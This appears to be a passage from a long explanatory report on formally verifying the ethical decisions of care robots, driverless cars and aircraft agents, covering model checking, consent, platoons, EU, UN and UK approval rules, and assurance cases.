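The original formal model met the factory requirement of 95 per cent but the robot did not, which is strong evidence for comparing methods. The final agreement between the methods is weaker evidence, because the researchers had tuned the simulator and the formal model to the failure rates from the experiment. They give the average result as 87.9 ± 0.1 per cent, but this range shows only how closely the methods agree. With 88 successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 80 and 93 per cent.

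Individual results also differed from the average. Four of the ten participants succeeded every time, while one succeeded in only six of ten attempts. The researchers attributed all the missed pressure readings to people who pulled more gently than usual. None of the participants had a physical disability that affected the task, and most had worked with robots. Frail patients, who most need a care robot, might pull gently every time, so a robot with these sensors could fail most often with them.

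Some disagreements remained on other requirements, and the researchers did not try to resolve them. One such requirement was that the robot must hand over the leg if the person is ready. The robot passed all 446 simulated tests but only 88 of 98 tests with people. The simulation counted a person as ready if the robot's sensors indicated it, so it tested how the robot responded to its own sensor readings. In the experiment, the researchers judged readiness by watching what the person actually did.

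The opposite requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready, is closer to respecting a refusal. The experiment never tested it, because every participant was ready every time. The simulation did not test the speed limit that applies when the robot's hand is within 10 centimetres of the person, because the hand never came that close. The formal model could not check this limit either, because it did not include speeds or distances. Counting how often each requirement was tested is therefore as important as counting how often it passed.

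### When the planner has no rules to inspect

A model checker can verify a BDI agent's decisions because the agent's program has named beliefs and plans. A learned planner computes its decisions using thousands or millions of learned numbers. An *end-to-end* driving model turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking. It may contain no single value that means "pedestrian ahead", which a checker would need to verify a property such as "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake".

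Verification tools can still prove some things about a network. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, *x*), where *x* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either on or off, and for any given combination of on and off units, the network is a linear formula. A network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

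*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. Researchers verified the networks that label its sonar images, as well as parts of the complete control system. Street scenes are much more varied, and nobody can write a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian". Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer, but that answer may be wrong for the original image and every altered version.

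Another approach is to leave the planner unverified and check its proposals, as SANDRA does for manoeuvres suggested by a language model. Waldner and colleagues tried this with legal rules, using a robot arm that pushes a cube. A trained network, called a *world model*, predicts from a camera image what each push will do, and smaller networks extract the cube's predicted position from the world model. The planner discards any push that would move the cube into a forbidden cell. The central cell is forbidden unless a sign turns green.

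| Version | Runs that obeyed the law |
|---|---|
| No legal rules | about 11% |
| Rules with predicted positions | 64.7% |
| The same, with a 4-centimetre margin around the cube | 88.7% |
| Rules with true positions from the simulator | 93% |

The rules help a great deal, but errors in the predicted positions undo much of the benefit. The average error was 3.1 centimetres in cells 13.3 centimetres wide, and 1% of errors exceeded 19 centimetres. The rule requiring the arm to move the cube out of the forbidden cell took effect 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not there. A care robot with a similar fault would often call for help when nobody had fallen.

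The results also depend on how the researchers define "in the cell". When they counted the whole cube, it stayed out of the forbidden cell in 65.5 per cent of runs. When they counted only its centre, the figure for the same runs was 94.8 per cent. They have so far tested the method only in simulation.

A layer that checks an end-to-end driving model would need its own information about where other road users are, and the proof would depend on that information. The layer can reject a path that crosses a solid line, but if the model gives some pedestrians less room because of their age, each individual path may still pass the check.

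Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, suggest giving each ethical property a priority and using the properties throughout a model's development, including training, and when it chooses actions. Their program compares actions much as the unmanned aircraft's agent does. It would disclose confidential information to prevent serious harm, because preventing such harm has a higher priority than privacy. If two actions tie at every priority level, the program reports that the properties don't determine which to choose. Developers could use such cases to write new training examples.

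Designers can also mark a property as a strict rule, which outranks all the others. In Drechsler and Plump's example, non-discrimination is strict but protecting life is not, so the program would endanger someone's life rather than discriminate to save it. They present the ranking only as an illustration, but a hospital would want to test such cases before adopting a ranking of its own.

So far, Drechsler and Plump have demonstrated the comparison in a small C program that receives a ready-made description of each action, and have only outlined how to connect it to training. They acknowledge that training can make a violation unlikely without ruling it out, and that even a formally correct choice can be wrong if the system has misclassified the situation. In the kitchen example, the program would receive the description "user agreed" and rank its options correctly on that basis.

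## Which results carry over from aircraft

The researchers who verified the unmanned aircraft also used their tools, the agent language Gwendolen and the model checker AJPF, on search-and-rescue robots and a satellite (*Verifying autonomous systems*). *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct test for road vehicles. A *platoon* is a convoy in which a professional drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically.

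The tools carry over from aircraft more easily than the method built around them, because the method relied on several features of aviation that homes and roads lack. In the table, "with repair" means that a part of the method works after some redesign, and "fails" means that designers need to replace it.

| Part | Aircraft | Care robots | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decision-making agent | BDI agent that AJPF can check | Unchanged: governor of Bremner and colleagues | Unchanged for rule-based software: junction agent, platoon. Fails for end-to-end models |
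| Ranked list of concerns | One order per flight phase | With repair: consent can cancel a concern, as in SLEEC rules | With repair: rulebooks of Censi and colleagues |
| Planner that labels its options | Labels written by hand | Fails for privacy and autonomy: Dennis and Fisher | With repair: SANDRA's reachable sets, for collisions only |
| Contexts known in advance | One flight phase at a time | Fails in a home: SLEEC rules carry their own conditions | With repair: contexts overlap, as in the taxi of Alves and colleagues |
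| Written rulebook | Rules of the Air | With repair: people first have to write one, as for ALMI | With repair: traffic law needs numbers and exceptions |
| Trained people nearby | Pilots, air traffic controllers | Fails in a home. With repair in a hospital: DAISY leaves the decision to a clinician | Fails: the driver may not be ready |
| Time to decide | Enough to try plans in turn | Unchanged for conversations. Fails when someone is about to fall | With repair: SANDRA keeps a fail-safe plan ready |
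| Few other actors | One intruder | With repair: few people, but the model must let them do anything | With repair: Kamali and colleagues check one vehicle at a time |

The use of a separate agent has carried over best from aircraft. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends it for autonomous systems in general. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes using Gwendolen and AJPF again for robots in dangerous places.

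The rulebook needs more work. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) reports that fully formalising the rules would be impractical even in aviation. In care, the people who write the rules also have to understand the problems the checker finds, but *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people without technical training find the counterexamples for SLEEC rules hard to interpret.

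In aviation, designers can also expect others to behave competently. When Dennis and colleagues needed an intruder aircraft that failed to take evasive action, they imagined a malicious or badly trained pilot. On a street or in a home, untrained people are the norm. The person inside an automated vehicle may not be able to help either. Alves and colleagues note that the law generally requires the driver to be ready to take over, but that nobody can realistically expect this at all times.

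The aircraft agent Ethan also had time to turn right, see whether the danger had passed, and try another plan if it had not. For example, if the sensor detects an intruder 6 kilometres away and the two aircraft are closing at 200 m/s, the agent has 30 seconds. A car travelling at 12 m/s when a cyclist falls 9 metres ahead has three-quarters of a second, so its first choice has to be right. The time available to care robots varies more. Dennis and Fisher point out that a governor mediating between a patient and a caregiver has longer to think than a robot preventing an accident.

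### A home has no flight phases

Ethan's ranking of concerns depends on the phase of flight, which is always known because the aircraft's own program sets it. When the sensor reports an intruder, the agent replaces its belief that it is cruising with the belief that it is avoiding a collision. It switches back once the intruder has gone.

A care robot has to work out what is happening from the people around it, and several things may be happening at once. Its designers might write one ranking for visits and another for medicine times.

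| Context | Rank 2 (worse) | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor present | Revealing the resident's medicine | Interrupting a conversation |
| Medicine due | Letting a dose lapse | Interrupting a conversation |

A neighbour is visiting at five o'clock, so both contexts apply. The robot can remind the resident aloud, which reveals her medicine and interrupts the conversation, or it can stay silent and let her miss the dose. The designers never compared revealing the medicine with missing a dose. If the program compares the numbers anyway, the options tie at rank 2, and the program chooses silence because it interrupts nobody. The robot would then skip the reminder whenever a visitor was talking, although no one had decided that it should.

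Dennis and colleagues foresaw this gap and left it to future work. One fix is to write a ranking for every combination of contexts, but ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. SLEEC rules avoid this problem by attaching conditions to each rule, but the rules can then conflict, and a checker has to find the conflicts. A hospital is easier to handle than a home because meals, therapy sessions and ward rounds follow a timetable.

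Driving falls between the two, because road types and junctions are easy to list but conditions overlap. The taxi of Alves and colleagues has three emergency levels: yellow for an obstacle it can avoid, orange for a harsh environment such as an icy road, and red for an obstacle it cannot avoid. If the driver is not ready to take over at the orange or red level, the taxi sounds an alarm and either slows down (orange) or brakes (red).

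If both levels apply, the taxi brakes, simply because the plan for obstacles comes first in the program. That may be the wrong response on ice. The two properties concerned are, in simplified form,

G((B *unavoidable obstacle* ∧ ¬B *driver ready*) → *brakes*)

G((B *harsh environment* ∧ ¬B *driver ready*) → *slows down*).

When there is an obstacle on an icy road, the formulas require different actions at the same time. The designers would have to add a fourth level for this combination, with its own response.

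### Consent and a single order of concerns

A total order ranks every pair of concerns in advance. But whether a care robot should put a person's wishes or her health first depends on what she has agreed to, how well she understands it and what is at stake.

Two cases show that a single ranking of ethical concerns cannot work. When a lucid resident refuses to attend a therapy session, the robot should accept her answer. When a confused resident with a possible fracture refuses help, the robot should call a nurse. Suppose the policy contains just two concerns, overriding a refusal and neglecting someone's health. If overriding a refusal ranks as worse, the robot leaves the confused resident on the floor. If neglect ranks as worse, it presses the lucid resident to attend. If the two rank equally, the policy does not determine what the robot does in either case.

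The designers can repair the policy by dividing the concerns more finely. From worst to least serious, an order that handles both cases is:

1. overriding a lucid refusal
2. leaving a serious injury untreated
3. overriding a confused refusal
4. missing a therapy session.

This is still a total order, so the aircraft agent's way of comparing plans would work. But the robot has to tell lucid from confused and serious from minor, and every further distinction adds entries. The comparison may also become hard to express as a list. GenEth is a program that learns a principle from ethicists' judgements. In its eldercare simulation, the learned principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, even though Dennis and Fisher describe the case study as fairly simple.

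Consent is also difficult to handle because it can remove a concern altogether. All the concerns in Dennis and colleagues' policy are in force at the same time, so a robot with the concern "do not enter the bathroom" would count a violation even when the resident had called it in, and might choose a less useful plan that kept it outside. The concern has to be "do not enter the bathroom without consent". SLEEC rules handle this with defeaters, which Feng and colleagues' tool converts into ordinary logical conditions before checking a ruleset. Designers could write the conditions into a ranked policy in the same way.

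This problem arises less often with cars, because pedestrians do not consent to risks from passing traffic. It can arise with passengers, for example when an ill passenger asks the car not to stop.

### Risks that the planner does not predict

Ethan's choice depends on the labels its planner attaches to each plan. For the aircraft, the ethical concerns were mostly collisions and breaches of flying rules, which a planner could in principle predict from positions and speeds. Many risks in care would not show up in a simulation of movement. Dennis and Fisher suggest that simulating the flow of information might reveal privacy risks on social media, but probably not in small groups such as a family and its health workers. For example, whether a daughter may hear about her mother's diagnosis depends on their relationship.

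A missing label does more damage than one might expect, because the agent prefers plans with few labels. Suppose a planner returns one plan with a minor risk and three with a serious risk, and it misses each serious risk 5 per cent of the time, independently. A serious plan whose label is missing looks harmless, so the agent chooses it over the minor one. The chance that this happens is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent.

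The figure is 40 per cent with ten serious plans. More options from the planner can therefore make the agent's choices worse, even though the agent always picks the least unethical plan on its list.

Dennis and Fisher propose using a separate program, which they call an *evidential reasoner*, to assess each kind of risk. One might simulate movement while another assesses privacy. An *ethical arbiter* would then compare the options. Engineers could verify the arbiter by itself and measure the accuracy of each reasoner separately. Their design includes a reasoner for privacy, but they don't say how to build it. Until someone builds one, a care robot should probably treat an option as risky if nothing has assessed its effect on privacy, and ask the person concerned.

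A car can use reachable sets to label physical risks cautiously, and will then fail to flag a possible collision only if an assumption about other road users is wrong. The sets do not capture subtler harms, such as frightening a cyclist by passing at a legal distance.

### Platoons as a test of the agent tools

To join a platoon, a vehicle requests permission from the leader. If it is joining in the middle, the leader first instructs the vehicle behind that place to widen its gap from about 5 metres to about 17. The driver of the joining vehicle then changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control takes over in the new lane, and automatic steering starts once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one ahead.

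Kamali and colleagues wrote the decision-makers in Gwendolen and checked a follower's program with AJPF. One requirement was that a vehicle must not start to change lane before it has the leader's agreement:

G(*wants to join* → (¬*changes lane* W B *agreement*)).

The operator W means "unless", so the formula means that the vehicle does not change lane unless it first believes it has agreement. The researchers also verified that the vehicle never switches to automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, and that it eventually changes lane once it has permission. The verification took around 12 hours, whereas each property of the aircraft's ethical choices took less than half a minute to verify.

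For brevity, the paper states most of its safety properties in a weaker form, which covers only runs where the agreement never arrives. A vehicle that changed lane and received agreement ten seconds later would satisfy this weaker form. The program's lane-change plan does require agreement, so the stronger property probably holds too, but an approver should ask which formula the checker tested.

AJPF could not handle a whole platoon and has no clocks. The researchers therefore modelled a leader and three followers as timed automata and checked them with Uppaal, which took less than three seconds per property. They confirmed, for example, that no vehicle receives permission to join until the vehicle that will be behind it has made room. They also found that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50.

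These times do not match the paper's estimates for the separate steps. The paper gives 15 to 25 seconds for changing lane, and 5 to 15 seconds each for adjusting a gap and for closing up. Joining involves two gap adjustments, one lane change and one closing-up, for a total of 30 to 70 seconds. Leaving involves one gap adjustment and one lane change, for a total of 20 to 40 seconds. Both reported ranges would be right if adjusting a gap took 15 to 25 seconds, so the paper's estimate for that step is probably a mistake.

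Kamali and colleagues prove that the two kinds of result can be combined. AJPF checks each agent in an untimed environment, where a message that takes at most three seconds in the real system may take any length of time. This environment allows everything the real one does and more, so a property that holds there also holds in the timed system. Uppaal then checks the timing of the whole platoon, with each agent reduced to the messages and commands it exchanges.

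The theorem applies only if no formula puts a deadline on a belief. "The vehicle finishes within five seconds" is acceptable, but "the agent believes within five seconds that it has finished" is not. Verifying a care robot would often require the second kind of formula, for example to check that it recognises a refusal within a few seconds. The researchers also built the Uppaal model by hand. To link it to the agent's code, they extracted formulas from the model and verified them on the code.

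The verified program omits the safety procedures for handling late messages and for dissolving the platoon when communication fails. When these procedures were added to the program, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

The properties also leave out an ethical exception. The requirement forbids a vehicle from leaving without permission "except in emergency cases", but the printed formula forbids switching off automatic speed control without permission even in an emergency. If the leader never answered, a program that satisfied the formula would keep a driver in the convoy even if her passenger needed a hospital. The platoon study is good evidence that the tools work on vehicles, but it did not test the ranking of ethical concerns.

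### Reusing a tool and reusing a guarantee

Gwendolen and AJPF needed few changes to work on cars, but every property needed a new check. The aircraft's head-on rule, under which the agent turns right if it believes something is approaching, illustrates why.

If an engineer put the same plans into a British car, AJPF would still prove the same property. But the car would respond to oncoming traffic by steering right, into its path, because British drivers keep left. The property makes sense for aircraft only because they follow the Rules of the Air and have open space around them.

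There is a simple condition under which a guarantee does carry over. Suppose model *O* satisfies φ in all its runs. If every run of a new system *N* is also a run of *O*, then *N* satisfies φ as well:

if *O* ⊨ φ and runs(*N*) ⊆ runs(*O*), then *N* ⊨ φ.

The aircraft results do not carry over to a car, because a child can run out in front of a car and the aircraft model has no corresponding event. Verifying the car requires building and checking a new model.

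The condition can hold when engineers extend a system they have already verified. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller that decides whether a lane change is safe. Each vehicle *reserves* the stretch of road it occupies or would need in order to stop, and *claims* the stretch it wants to move into. It may turn a claim into a reservation only if changing lane is safe. The original model had allowed lane changes to succeed or fail without this check. The new controller restricts what the vehicle can do, so the earlier properties should still hold, but the researchers had to prove this and show that the new system cannot get stuck.

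The paper reuses the agent program and does not repeat the 12-hour check. Its introduction says the agent's code stayed the same, but a later section mentions "minor changes". If those changes affected the agent's decisions, the old AJPF result would no longer cover them.

Engineers can also keep part of a guarantee. For the rescue robot in *Verifying autonomous systems*, the researchers proved

G(B *can leave* → (B *found someone* ∨ B *area empty*)).

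Verifying the program can show that the robot leaves only when it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors detect every survivor, the robot leaves only when it has found someone or the area really is empty. This second result depends on the sensors and the site as well as the program. If the same robot is moved to a building where rubble can hide people, the first result still holds, but the second needs a new argument.

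The check of the aircraft agent with unnamed plans comes closest to applying in any domain. It would hold for a car that used the same code and had no more plans or concerns than the check covered, but it would not show that the car's concerns, ranks or labels were right.

### From care and road work back to aircraft

There is less evidence that work on healthcare robots and driverless cars has influenced work on aircraft. The clearest example is SLEEC rules, whose developers have worked largely with care robots. One of the nine rulesets that Feng and colleagues checked was for a forest-protection drone. This shows that the rule language can describe a drone's obligations, but not that it has changed how anyone verifies aircraft.

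Drechsler and Plump cite newer work by Ghosh and Smith, who combine deontic logic with formal verification and demonstrate the approach on an unmanned aircraft. It allows for changing contexts and several agents, whereas Ethan's designers assumed that every context was known and that only one applied at a time. Those assumptions are hard to maintain in homes and on roads, but Drechsler and Plump do not say that research on healthcare robots or driverless cars prompted the change.

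Separating timing from beliefs, as in the platoon work, could also help with aircraft. The aircraft agent's collision rule sets no deadline for switching to emergency avoidance. Engineers could add one by checking a timed model alongside the agent. The deadline would have to apply to something observable, such as the agent's request for an avoidance route, because the platoon theorem does not cover deadlines on beliefs.

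## Using a proof to get a robot or car approved

A developer who has proved something about a care robot or driverless car still has to convince the people who decide whether it may be used. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) describes certification as a negotiation with a legal authority about whether the developer has explored and dealt with the relevant safety requirements. By then, researchers had often used model checking to support certification for safety, but rarely for ethics.

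In one of the paper's examples, a drone about to run out of battery above a football stadium can either crash into the crowd or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. The researchers use counterexamples to show an engineer why the program permits or refuses an action. An approver also has to judge whether the principle behind the choice is acceptable.

Engineering standards already accept formal verification as a way to find software faults. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, recommends it for software whose failure would be most dangerous. None of the laws and standards described below requires a formal proof of ethical behaviour, but several impose ethical duties, and a proof could be evidence that a robot or car meets them.

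### Cars in Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a car may drive itself on British roads. The car first needs type approval, which covers technical standards. It must then pass a *self-driving test* to be authorised. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a car passes if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally".

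The minister must judge this with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

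The draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Most of the principles concern safety and traffic law, but two go beyond these. Cars should be considerate around people at greater risk, such as cyclists, children and disabled people, and they should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

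A proof about a car's decisions could help show that it meets the principle on being considerate, if someone defined "considerate" as a number, such as a passing distance. It could not show that the principle on disproportionate risk is met, because that depends on who gets hurt across a whole fleet. Suppose driverless cars cut injuries in a city from 1,000 a year to 500, but injuries to cyclists rise from 100 to 120. The fleet would conflict with the principle even if every car had passed every cyclist at the proven distance.

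The government left explainability out of the principles because it thinks explainability fits better in other parts of the framework. A developer can therefore expect questions about how the car drives before questions about why it chose an action.

### The UN and EU rules

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which have the same content but belong to different international agreements. Countries that apply the UN Regulation accept one another's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China voted for the Global Technical Regulation, which does not include mutual recognition. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, and the UK government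 also expects early 2027, but UN News (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote.

The rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road and a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A developer could include a proof in the safety case. The UK government's summary of the rules mentions neither formal proof nor any ethical duty beyond safety.

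The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, and these contain explicit ethical duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a car to

- give the highest priority to protecting human life
- give no weight to people's personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable
- protect people outside the car no less than people inside it.

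Proofs are better than test drives for showing that a car meets these duties. Testers cannot stage fatal collisions, but a checker can compare the planner's choices in two such situations where the people differ only in age. It can also search for any case in which the planner puts a passenger's life above a pedestrian's.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how vulnerable road users are. This could conflict with the ban on weighing personal characteristics, since a child's age is a personal characteristic and also makes her more vulnerable. The two rules are compatible if they are read to mean that the car may slow down more for children in ordinary traffic but must ignore age once it cannot avoid endangering someone's life. A developer would have to agree on this reading with the approver before writing the formula.

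Some of the numbers that designers would otherwise have to choose are in the regulation too. When an automated car turns across traffic that has priority, its planner must assume that the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². On these figures, a driver travelling at 15 m/s needs

15 × 1.5 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 60 metres

to stop, which is four seconds of driving. The junction agent described earlier treats *safe gap* as simply true or false, and its designers could use this figure to define the term.

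Approval authorities check the manufacturer's documents and carry out their own spot checks and tests. The documents must describe the methods and tools used, the results and their uncertainty, so they could include a proof. The regulation also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about eight years for a thousand cars driving ten hours a day. Authorities therefore have to rely partly on arguments about the design.

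So far the EU has limited these approvals to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts the limit first for cars that park themselves and leaves the ethical duties unchanged.

### Cars in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal official approves the driving software before sale. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle afterwards and order a recall. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and some, such as California, require permits. A developer would probably use a proof in a permit application, in reply to an NHTSA investigation or in court. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the US delegation said in January 2026 that it intended to publish the draft UN rules for public comment.

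### Care robots

The law that applies to a care robot depends on what its maker says it is for. A robot that fetches ingredients is regulated as a machine. If the maker sells the same robot to monitor a disease or compensate for a disability, it becomes a medical device. In the EU, an independent organisation called a *notified body* has to assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices, while makers of most other machines can assess their own products.

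| Text | Status in October 2026 | Ethical content beyond physical safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies | Little: mainly safety and performance |
| EU machinery law | A 2006 directive applies until a new regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 | The new regulation covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine |
| EU AI Act | Some bans apply, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet | Risks to fundamental rights, and human oversight |
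| ISO 13482, for personal care robots that are not medical devices | Voluntary | Little: mainly physical hazards |
| BS 8611, for robots in general | Voluntary | Ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a robot to respect a refusal. It will require developers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to a robot that needs a notified body's approval as a medical device.

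Until then, an assessor could approve a care robot without examining how it handles a refusal. But the AI Act already bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour. EU data protection law also applies, since a call for help usually reveals something about a resident's health.

BS 8611 is the only text in the table that is mainly about ethics. Since it does not prescribe ethical requirements, a developer cannot prove that a robot "meets BS 8611" by checking a formula taken from it.

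### An assurance case for respecting a refusal

A safety case is one kind of *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Separate boxes record the context and the assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle project that used this notation. It also describes a drone for inspecting mines, which must retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. The evidence for the drone's safety included a hazard analysis, laboratory experiments and simulated mines with people in them.

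The following is an invented case for a robot in an English care home. Its main claim is that "the robot respects a competent refusal of help". The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she cannot. The robot should therefore accept a refusal unless it has grounds to believe that she lacks capacity:

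G((B *refused* ∧ ¬B *lacks capacity* ∧ ¬B *fire*) → ¬*calls for help*).

The exception for fire protects the other residents. The rule is stricter than ALMI's revised one, which bans a call for only a minute.

| Claim or assumption | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula expresses the right duty | Residents, carers, a nurse and a lawyer agree on what should happen in a set of scenarios | They disagree about a resident who has hit her head |
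| The decision program obeys the formula | **Proof**: a model checker explores every run of the program with a stated environment model | The checker finds a run in which the robot calls |
| The robot recognises refusals in time | Trials with residents, including people with slurred speech and rooms with a radio on | The robot misses refusals or hears them too late |
| The robot is right about capacity | A record kept by clinical staff for this type of decision, and regular checks that the resident still responds | The record is out of date, or she loses consciousness between checks |
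| The robot believes there is a fire only when the alarm sounds | Tests of the connection to the alarm | A faulty connection reports a fire |
| Nothing else calls for help on the robot's behalf | A review of every device and person able to make the call | A fall detector in the building dials automatically |
| The environment model covers what happens in the home | Logs from a trial period, replayed through the model | A log contains an event that the model does not allow |
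| The robot runs the program that was checked | A version check at start-up and a new proof after each update | The version numbers differ |

The proof supports one row of the table, and most of the work goes into the other rows. Some of that work is slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot misses no more than 1 per cent of refusals, the developer needs about 299 trials without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. An average over all residents could hide poor results for people who have had a stroke, so the developer would need a similar number of trials with them.

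The row about other devices is easy to overlook. The formula covers only the robot's own calls, but a call from another device would override a resident's refusal of help just as much.

The case is also incomplete, because a robot that never calls anyone would satisfy the formula. The approver should require a second case arguing that the robot gets help when a resident accepts it or cannot answer.

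### Certifying rules and principles

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) suggests organising the evidence for approval by dividing a system's behaviour into three layers. *Reactions* are fast responses, such as the adjustments that keep a car in its lane. *Rules* are explicit requirements, such as traffic law. *Principles* guide the system when the rules conflict or do not cover a situation. When software replaces the trained person who would handle the rules and principles, the approver needs evidence about all three layers.

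Engineers could test a car's steering on a track, use a model checker to verify that it follows the rules on overtaking, and check separately that it crosses a solid line only when its ranking of principles justifies doing so. An approver could then first authorise a car that obeys the rules and stops safely when they conflict, and later authorise one that is allowed to break them. The approver would still need to decide which principles are acceptable.

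*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for arguing about that decision. The developer uses it to argue that a particular system is ethically acceptable to use in a particular setting because it brings benefits, avoids unacceptable harm, respects people's autonomy, and distributes the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy fairly. The researchers applied the template to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre.

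The refusal case above would fill only the autonomy part of this template. The fairness argument would also address whether the residents whose refusals the robot misses most often are the ones who benefit least from it, a question the formula cannot express. Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2022) focuses more on how a project team makes decisions, so a case built that way would also record whom the team consulted and why it rejected the alternatives.

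### Cost, assessors and false confidence

Critics can object that proofs take too long. Some of the checks described earlier took days, and every update may require a new one. A compulsory proof could also delay machines that would save lives. The UK government argued similarly against a safety standard higher than "careful and competent", because it expected a higher standard to slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits.

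Supporters can reply that a developer needs to prove only a few properties of a small decision program, and that tools can automatically redo much of the proof work after an update. This argument is strong for a care robot with explicit rules but weaker for an end-to-end driving model, which has no such program to check. A law requiring proofs for every car would in effect ban these models unless they had a separate checking layer. It seems more reasonable to give credit for a proof where one is possible than to require one in every case.

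Also, few people can both read temporal logic and understand dementia care or traffic law. An assessor who cannot read the formula has to trust that the developer translated the requirement correctly, and several published formulas are weaker than the requirements they represent. Approvers could share specialists, as they do in other technical fields, but training them takes time. An assessor without a background in logic can still ask the developer to introduce a fault, such as by swapping two priorities in the program or deleting the exception for fire, and see whether the checker reports it.

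The danger of false confidence is harder to answer. A mathematical proof sounds conclusive, and a buyer who reads "verified ethical" may not ask which property the developer verified. Supporters of assurance cases reply that a case lists the assumptions next to the proof, where an assessor can challenge them. But the developer writes the case and has an interest in its conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. It found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and missed serious dangers.

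An ethics case could fail in the same way, perhaps more easily, because a robot could overrule residents for months without a crash to reveal the problem. Assessors can reduce this risk by having an independent reviewer look for evidence against each claim, and by requiring the developer to report failed assumptions after approval. Developers should also state the verified property in any public claim. A buyer can see what is left out of a claim such as "The robot does not call for help when it believes that a competent resident has refused, unless there is a fire", even though it is less impressive than "verified ethical".

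### Questions for a developer who claims verified ethical behaviour

1. What exact property did you prove, and what requirement does it represent? Show one run that satisfies it and one that violates it. If the property's condition never arises in the model, the proof says nothing about the machine's behaviour.
2. Who chose the rules and priorities? Did patients, residents, pedestrians or others whom the machine will affect take part, and what did you do when they disagreed?
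3. Did the checker explore every run, or only a sample, a fixed number of steps or a limited number of options?
4. Did it check the program itself or a separate model? If it checked a model, how do you know that the two match?
5. Which beliefs does the property depend on, and how often are they wrong for the people whom the machine is most likely to misunderstand?
6. What can people and objects do in reality that they cannot do in your environment model?
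7. Could a machine that does nothing satisfy the property? If so, which other property requires it to act, and by when?
8. Can a remote operator, another device or a different part of the software cause the forbidden outcome without going through the verified program?
9. Which version did you verify, which version is running now, and what do you recheck after an update?
10. How will you find out that an assumption has failed, whom will you tell, and what failure would make you take the machine out of service?
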